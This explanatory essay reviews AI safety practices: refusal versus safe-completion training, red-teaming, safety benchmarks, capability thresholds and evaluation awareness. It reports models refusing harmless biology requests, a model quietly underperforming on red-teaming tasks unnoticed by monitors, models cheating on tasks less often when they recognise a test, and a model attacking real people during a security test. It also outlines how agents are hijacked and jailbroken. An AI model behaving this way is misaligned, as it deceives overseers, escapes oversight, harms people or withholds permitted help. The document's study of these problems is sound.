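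OpenAI's new method, safe completion, judges the answer instead. It gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h × s

A detailed, dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness (h) and 0 for safety (s), so it earns no reward. A bare refusal with an h of 0.2 and an s of 1 earns 0.2. A general overview that leaves out the dangerous details might earn 0.7. The model therefore learns to help as much as the policy allows. It can also earn some reward by explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives, and it should still decline if the user clearly intends harm.

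Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training. Human reviewers judged the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%.

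GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader classed 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ so much that the whole gap can't be attributed to safe completion. In the controlled pair, the model trained on safe completion was as safe in biology as the one trained to refuse, and it was more helpful.

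Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how it was scored. OpenAI's automatic graders gave a flat refusal the lowest mark for helpfulness, so any model that adds advice to its refusals will score higher. The controlled model also became slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

A test by an outside campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, suggested the opposite. The group sent GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o 120 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. Futurism reported that GPT-5 had answered several requests that GPT-4o refused. With only 120 prompts, a gap of 11 could be due to chance, and the two models differ in more than their safety training. But the result illustrates a risk of the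 new approach, that a model may misjudge how much it can safely say when it could simply have refused.

Safe completions also make safety harder to measure. In an addendum to its GPT-5 documentation, OpenAI says its main safety metric is whether the model's output breaks policy, rather than whether the model refused. This is a better measure, but it takes more judgement to apply. Weidener and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 17% of dual-use biology requests and partly answered another 64%. A count of refusals can't show whether those partial answers were harmless overviews or usable instructions.

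In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, still declined 71% of the HarmBench requests in Jordan's tests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on safe and informative answers, but its own method keeps the model's existing decision about when to refuse and improves what the model says afterwards. Developers in 2026 thus still train models to refuse, and often also train them to reason about policy and to give more helpful answers where those are safe.

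### What refusals achieve

Refusal training works against people who simply type in a harmful request. Before safety training, the three models in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave harmful answers to between a third and nearly three quarters of the 420 requests, and every method they tried cut that share by about half or more. Even when explaining why it had moved on from refusal training, OpenAI said that it "can work quite well for obviously harmful prompts". But the benefit isn't automatic. On Weidener and colleagues' list of 15 requests that any safe model should decline, three of the 19 models refused just once in 75 attempts.

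Shallow training may be enough for this purpose. A teenager who asks an angry question on impulse, or a would-be fraudster with no technical skill, uses the model under much the same conditions as a standard test. The test score is therefore a fair guide to how the model will respond to them, but a poor guide to what a skilled and persistent attacker could achieve. It's also uncertain how much harm refusals prevent, because these studies measured models' answers and didn't track whether people gave up or looked elsewhere after a refusal.

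### Did developers keep refusal training too long?

Refusal training clearly meets the first condition, that scores on refusal tests can rise without models becoming safer. Adding five words to the start of each answer gave untrained models nearly perfect scores, and Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate in its test but barely distinguished harmless requests from dual-use ones.

There is fairly good evidence that adopters relied on refusal rates. Weidener and colleagues write that academic and company safety evaluations have mainly reported these rates, without showing how well models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues report that cybersecurity agencies in Germany and the United States recommend methods such as RLHF and supervised fine-tuning as a defence against attacks, and criticise the agencies for assuming that these methods reliably work. But companies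 also compete to report fewer false refusals, which rewards a model for answering.

The third condition, that developers kept the technique despite contrary evidence or passed over a better rival, is mostly not met. Refusal training had a real effect on ordinary users, so developers had good reason to keep it, and OpenAI changed its method twice within about a year of Qi and colleagues' paper. It may have done so partly for commercial reasons, since over-refusal annoys customers in a way that shallow alignment doesn't. Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to meeting the condition, because it declined far more harmless biology requests than its predecessor even though more refusals could no longer improve its record on the dual-use ones. But we could count this as choosing the appearance of safety only if we knew that Anthropic made the change to raise refusal rates, and not as a precaution against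 dangers that the 141 requests didn't cover.

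## Why did red-teaming spread, and what does it establish?

Red-teaming spread because chatbots were hard to test in other ways, and because the name carried a reputation that soldiers and computer-security experts had built over decades. It can prove that a model has a weakness, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Whether it makes a model safer depends on what the developer does with the findings.

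### From war games to chatbots

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces represented its own forces and red pieces the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to these colours. American planners also used them in the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified systems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA created red teams with the broader task of challenging assumptions that their colleagues had stopped questioning.

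Security red teams tested much more than software. They might probe a company's network, try to get past its locked doors and impersonate a colleague to trick its staff.

Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018 to look for offensive and false output as well as security holes. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 people involved in red-teaming and observations of three public events. It reports that the major developers of generative models took up the practice in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. That February, DeepMind used a language model to write prompts that exposed bad behaviour. In April, OpenAI described how experts had searched its image generator, DALL·E 2, for problems such as bias and explicit content. In August, Anthropic reported on crowdworkers who had tried to provoke harmful answers, using their own judgement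 of what counted as harmful.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. In the card, OpenAI called all the testers "red teamers" for simplicity, although some had been doing stress tests, and asked for clearer terminology.

That August, thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, signed up to attack eight language models in a contest that the White House co-hosted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and getting one to reveal a fake credit card number.

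Governments soon wrote red-teaming into policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned it eight times (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose how they test them adversarially. Companies also cite red-teaming in their own commitments. OpenAI lists it among its evaluation methods in its entry to a G7 reporting scheme, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The practice is still growing, and in July 2026 Microsoft described a new alliance of outside red-teamers from several regions (Siva Kumar (2026), *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

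### Why developers chose it

The people Singh and colleagues interviewed gave a practical reason for red-teaming. One safety practitioner said it was there to "make up for the fact that we don't have very good evaluation". Conventional benchmarks work best when a system has a narrow job and a limited set of right answers, but a chatbot accepts almost any request and can answer in countless ways. Its developers also don't fully know what its training data contained, can't foresee all its uses, and have to assume that anyone who can write a sentence can attack it.

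That is a reason to use red-teaming based on how well it works, at least compared with the alternatives. Red-teaming also appeals to people for reasons less related to its effectiveness. People who associate red teams with armies and intelligence agencies may assume that an AI red team is equally rigorous. A single shocking answer from a chatbot is also more vivid than a change in an average score. The term can cover both an afternoon's contest and six months of expert work.

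A basic exercise is also easy to run, because testers need only a chat window. Automation reduces the work further. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that, according to the paper's subtitle, cuts the work from weeks to hours. The platform grades each fault by severity, saves the evidence and labels it with the matching categories from published security standards. Engineers can use these records to repair faults, and compliance departments can use them to show that testing took place. A company that runs only the easy version may still get some of the credit due to the more demanding one, because both are called red-teaming.

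### How the meaning narrowed

After the 2023 event at DEF CON, CSET observed that AI red-teaming had come to mean "prompt hacking", which is closer to stress-testing than to what security red teams do. This meaning leaves out attackers who steal a model or tamper with its training data, as well as AI systems that don't take written instructions. CSET noted that Google and NVIDIA had described broader programmes. But when CSET's researchers returned to the conference a year later, most of the people they spoke to took the term to mean testing by prompts (CSET, 2024).

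Some security professionals dislike the change. One told Singh and colleagues, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," and said it was to tell an organisation that it needed a risk assessment. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start before anyone builds a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI.

Testing with prompts is still a sensible place to start, since most misuse of a chatbot would happen through prompts. But testers who only write prompts won't learn whether anyone at the company is responsible for acting on their report.

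Some red-teaming has narrowed further, to a fixed list of prompts. In November 2026 the company Scale reported how often models gave forbidden help in response to 1,849 prompts about cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) puts the rate at 44% for the leading model with openly available weights and below 1% for the two best closed models. Such a score is useful for comparing models, but it is a benchmark result, and testers using a fixed list can't adapt to each system. The article also recommends testing models as agents that write and run code, with experts judging what they build.

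### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues tried to find out what companies and researchers were doing when they said they were red-teaming. They reviewed 104 research papers and public accounts of six exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON.

The exercises differed in purpose and structure. One looked for specific risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Some consisted of a single round, and others used early results to decide what to test next. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaking private data.

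The settings varied even more. Teams consisted of chosen experts, crowdworkers, conference visitors or language models. In two cases testing lasted six or seven months before release, whereas crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. People with so little time tended to return to topics where harmful answers came easily, so the more difficult risks could go untested.

Follow-up was the hardest part to assess. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three produced public examples of what the testers had found, and companies often gave no details of their fixes. Developers also said little publicly in response to the research papers. One exception was OpenAI's response to an attack that made ChatGPT repeat its training data. The researchers told the company about the attack and published 90 days later, and OpenAI acted only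 after publication.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk would "verge on security theater", a term for measures that reassure people without protecting them. They also warned that it could become an "approval-stamping process" if companies announce that they have red-teamed a model without revealing what they found or fixed. But they accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. No exercise stopped a release, but this is weak evidence against red-teaming, because a company that shelves a model has little reason to publish a report about it.

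A later experiment shows how much a red-teaming exercise's results depend on the people who design it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. They had the same AI attacker follow each version and send 100 attacks to each of five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

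Changing the instructions changed how often the attacks succeeded. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both worked better than moderately specific ones. Instructions with examples were associated with more successful attacks, while instructions that defined the harm were associated with fewer. Human testers might respond differently to the same wording. Even so, a company could record fewer successful attacks on the same model just by giving its testers less effective instructions, without intending to or noticing.

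### What a clean result proves

Statistics can show how much reassurance to take from a test that finds nothing. Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests. If someone tests it on n independent requests, the probability that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

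(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Possible failures in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
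| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand trials without a failure still leave room for up to 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. That rate may be acceptable for mild failures, but not for help with a biological weapon. Getting the limit down to one in a million would take three million such trials, which no human team could carry out.

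The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a team thinks of ten attacks and rewords each a hundred times, it may learn little more from those thousand trials than from ten. Ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

Attackers also break the assumption that future requests will resemble the ones in the test. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards every time. A test with a thousand random wordings has a 99% chance of missing it. But attackers search for that wording, and once one of them posts it online, it works for everyone who copies it.

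Persistence also helps attackers. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Even repeating the same prompt can work, because models' answers are partly random. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each of a set of attack prompts. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest, so a tester who tried each prompt once could have badly underestimated the danger.

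Red-teamers search for failures as attackers do, so their trials aren't a random sample of ordinary use. If a skilled team has tried hard to get harmful answers and failed, ordinary users probably won't get them by accident. The result is much weaker evidence about other attackers, who may have more time or a better idea. It also applies only to the conditions of the test. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) warns that a model that resists attacks in its usual operating state may not resist them in others.

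Automated red-teaming adds the risk that the tester will hold back. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reported that the model had underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. If a model like this finds no faults, it may have held back, and the system it tested may still have them.

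A failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model can fail that way, no matter how they chose their prompts, but they need repeated trials to find out how often it happens. According to CSET, participants at DEF CON in 2024 had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad output, so one bad answer was not enough.

### Do the findings lead to repairs?

The best evidence that red-teaming leads to repairs comes from close partnerships between developers and government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two such partnerships. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. The testers first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but when they combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, about half of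 their attacks succeeded. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI to test its safeguards against biological misuse. In each round, the testers attacked prototypes of the safeguards and OpenAI then strengthened them. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. Towards the end, finding an attack that worked across the whole system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. Because OpenAI fixed faults between rounds, the testers could move on to others, which they couldn't have done in a single round.

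This is the company's own account, although OpenAI reports the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The testers had help that most outsiders never get, including access to unreleased safeguards and to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also used other outside experts. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, that 16 of the attacks exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and that engineers made fixes before the launch.

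Uninvited testers have more trouble reporting the faults they find. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among policies that did address AI flaws, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Most people now use "red-teaming" to mean testing by jailbreak, so many companies decline to receive the findings that red-teaming produces.

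Someone who discovers an attack that works on many models usually has to notify each developer separately, so a report that reaches one company may not reach others whose models have the same weakness. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider this one of the main faults of the present system in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and that only three systems clearly allowed anonymous reports. They built a shared form to solve the problem of separate notification, with help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

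Some of the faults that red teams find have no simple fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) advises red teams to treat certain AI weaknesses as whole classes of attack that nobody can patch. Similarly, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the AI evaluator Transluce treats a fault as a security vulnerability only if a feasible technical fix exists, and puts most problems with models' behaviour in a separate category.

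A successful repair may block only the attack that prompted it. In tests of automatic repairs to ordinary software, *P2Patch* (2026) found that in two runs out of five, a patch that had passed its own check still allowed another attack on the same vulnerability. Language models may well be harder to repair than ordinary software, because developers can't point to the line of code that caused the fault. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test again after every repair.

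### Is it security theatre?

Red-teaming meets the first condition, because a company can look more careful without becoming safer. It can hire more testers, report more hours of testing and publish a clean result without fixing anything. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes one in which the company praises its "strong network" of red-teamers. The review gives that policy only 10% for open-ended testing by outsiders, because it doesn't commit the company to a process for finding new risks.

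The evidence on the second condition, that adopters relied on this appearance, is mixed. Policymakers endorsed red-teaming before anyone had agreed what it was. Biden's order defined it as a search for flaws and told agencies to write guidelines, but didn't specify who should test, for how long, or what should happen afterwards. Feffer and colleagues argue that public talk about red-teaming does more to reassure regulators than to solve a problem. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further and argues that the theatre interpretation fits how AI companies respond to safety concerns. But developers also had a good reason to rely on red-teaming, because it found faults that their other tests had missed.

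The third condition is mostly not met where testers and developers work together in repeated rounds. OpenAI's partnerships changed its products, so they had an effect, and no one has shown that developers passed over a more effective alternative. The broader red-teaming used in security may catch more problems, but these studies don't compare the two approaches, and a developer can use both.

The claim that alignment techniques are adopted because they look as if they work fits better when a company or regulator treats the fact that red-teaming took place as an assurance in itself. Feffer and colleagues documented the lack of published follow-up in 2024, and two years later Longpre and colleagues still found that reports often failed to reach the companies that needed them, yet red-teaming kept spreading. But the missing evidence is mostly about what companies did in private, so outsiders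 can't tell how many of the unpublished findings led to repairs and how many led only to a mention in a system card.

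## Do safety benchmarks and evaluations measure safety?

Many safety benchmarks partly measure how capable a model is, and tests for dangerous abilities, or threshold tests, can overstate or understate those abilities. Researchers try to raise benchmark scores and use them to choose among techniques, so a misleading benchmark can lead them to the wrong ones. Companies use threshold tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release, so a misleading result can lead them to release a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one.

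### Why evaluations became central

In September 2023 AI companies began to publish policies on what they would do if their models became dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had introduced the idea earlier that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) found that twelve companies had published policies and that nine of those policies set capability thresholds.

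These policies work in roughly the same way. A company describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and defines the ability that would make this possible. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company then tests its models for that ability and must add safeguards before releasing a model that has it. Nine of the policies also include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

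Most provisions of such a policy take effect only when a test result triggers them, so evaluations have far more influence than they would in a research paper. Making the provisions conditional also lets people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous agree on what to do if it does, which probably helped the policies spread.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish one from January 2027. Under SB 53, the framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. Governments also run tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Companies and governments needed a measurable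 trigger for safeguards, and evaluations could provide one even if they were not yet accurate.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

A model may do better on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable. In 2024 Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how often this happens in *Safetywashing*, a study that shares its title with Scholl's earlier post. They used 26 chat models and took three steps:

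1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more than another.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differed most. This sum is a model's capabilities score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the table.
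3. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety score and by capabilities score and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

An invented example with five models and two ability benchmarks shows how this works.

| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
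|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −2.12 | 30 | 65 |
| B | 40 | 65 | 0.00 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 55 | −0.35 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.35 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.12 | 55 | 60 |

When there are only two ability benchmarks and they rise together, the analysis always weights them equally. The capabilities score is then the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. Model A is 1.5 standard deviations below average on both, which gives −3/√2, or −2.12. The agreement between two rankings of n models is

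correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Ranking the models by truthfulness gives the same order as ranking them by ability, except that D and E change places. The sum of d² is therefore 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For resistance to jailbreaks, the same calculation gives −0.3.

A developer that replaces model A with model E can announce a 25-point gain in truthfulness even if all it did was train a larger model. The same replacement lowers resistance to jailbreaks by 5 points.

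The next table shows some of the actual results. Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
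| Lack of bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Lack of bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Lack of sycophancy | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with ability, so they did a poor job of distinguishing safety from ability. The main tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks did not correlate highly with ability. The strongly negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

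A benchmark's scoring formula can matter as much as its questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also rewards accuracy, so the first model scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and doing well on the Brier score. With a formula that measured only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was 0.20.

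### What does a high correlation prove?

A high correlation with ability doesn't make a property unimportant or a benchmark invalid. Experienced drivers have fewer accidents, but accident counts are still a reasonable measure of safe driving. If larger models really repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit whatever the cause.

Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can measure a desirable property and still correlate with general ability. But they argue that if truthfulness improves whenever companies train larger models, safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. They also point out that growth in ability increases a model's knowledge of weapons, so the model can become more truthful without becoming less dangerous overall.

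Their finding matters most for comparisons between different models, such as those in release announcements. A researcher who tests one model before and after applying a technique has ruled out most differences in ability. Ren and colleagues respond that researchers tend to stop controlling for ability over time. In research on image recognition, early measures of robustness controlled for general ability, but later ones didn't. That is a fair warning about how people will use a benchmark, but it doesn't undermine a controlled test that someone has run.

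The data are also old, covering models from 2024 or earlier. These range from tiny models to the best open models of the time, and such a wide range makes differences in ability stand out. The correlations could be weaker among today's leading models. The sycophancy result is probably the most outdated. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, so developers can apparently reverse the trend when they try.

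*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly supports Ren and colleagues. The study tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of the same ability generally ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks of refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection often didn't, even when they shared a label, and some pairs gave nearly unrelated or opposite rankings. Several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, agreed more with tests of ability than with one another. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

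A word such as "bias" may cover several distinct things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. But they also found that a benchmark's scoring method predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than its subject did. Benchmarks scored by an AI judge tended to agree with one another regardless of subject. A technique that earns higher scores from AI judges could therefore seem to improve several kinds of safety at once.

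### What 445 benchmarks left out

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the designers of language model benchmarks had established construct validity. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because researchers disagree about what terms like "harmlessness" mean. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

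Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. These checks matter because small differences are often due to chance. If two models answer 80% and 82% of 500 questions correctly, chance could easily explain the gap. It would have to be about five points to be convincing.

A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still contain a good benchmark, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment. The experts also agreed only moderately when two reviewed the same paper. Still, if nearly half of benchmark designers don't show that their test measures the right thing, people who choose techniques by benchmark scores are often relying on tests without evidence that they measure what they are named for. Regulators may do the same. As Bean and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate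 technical tools and benchmarks".

### Has the model crossed the threshold?

Threshold tests are less decisive than they sound. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It explained that Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below CB-2, and that these limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic based this judgement on a whole set of results rather than any single score.

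Anthropic decided in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the company's evidence, from teams that used the model on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents regularly, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed it. He described such assessments as "a function of vibes" and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

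Tests can also become too easy to provide evidence that a model lacks an ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 had similar limits. METR (2026) worked without pay and drafted its own summary, but it drew on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic, which could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR later published a broader assessment based on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained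 doubling as evidence that Opus 5.5 was below its threshold for AI research. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the speedup is above or below 2. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic looks for it in both a model's internal workings and what the model writes. In November 2026 it reported that awareness had shaped a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The critique *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and also found that the model usually considered that it might be in an alignment test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder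 to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Awareness makes a good score harder to interpret. If a model recognises a share a of its tests, then

measured failure rate = a × (failure rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment whose results can be put into this formula. The experiment gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

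Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of its tests, its measured cheating rate is 28.6%, and if a later version recognises 90% of them, the rate falls to 9.7%. The later version appears to cheat about a third as often, although both versions would cheat 34% of the time in real use if neither suspected a test.

The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But other results in the same post fit the pattern. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a larger set of tempting tasks, but still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system.

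Awareness of being tested doesn't make a test less valid if the model behaves the same way whether or not it notices. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way in both cases. We therefore need to know how much awareness changes behaviour, as well as how common it is. The main criticism from cheema is that Anthropic published little about the effect on behaviour. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does acknowledge, among its limitations, that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

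Even the experts who run safety tests disagree about what an improvement means. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test caused the improvement.

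Developers can also use a model's awareness of being tested to excuse a bad result, by arguing that the model thought nobody would really get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do the same damage as one that doesn't care whether it harms people.

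### Written tests and a real laboratory

Tests that are easy to run can also exaggerate danger. By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI warned that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help worked in practice. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' biological safety filters turned off. The others could use the internet but not AI. Nobody taught either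 group how to do the experiments, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

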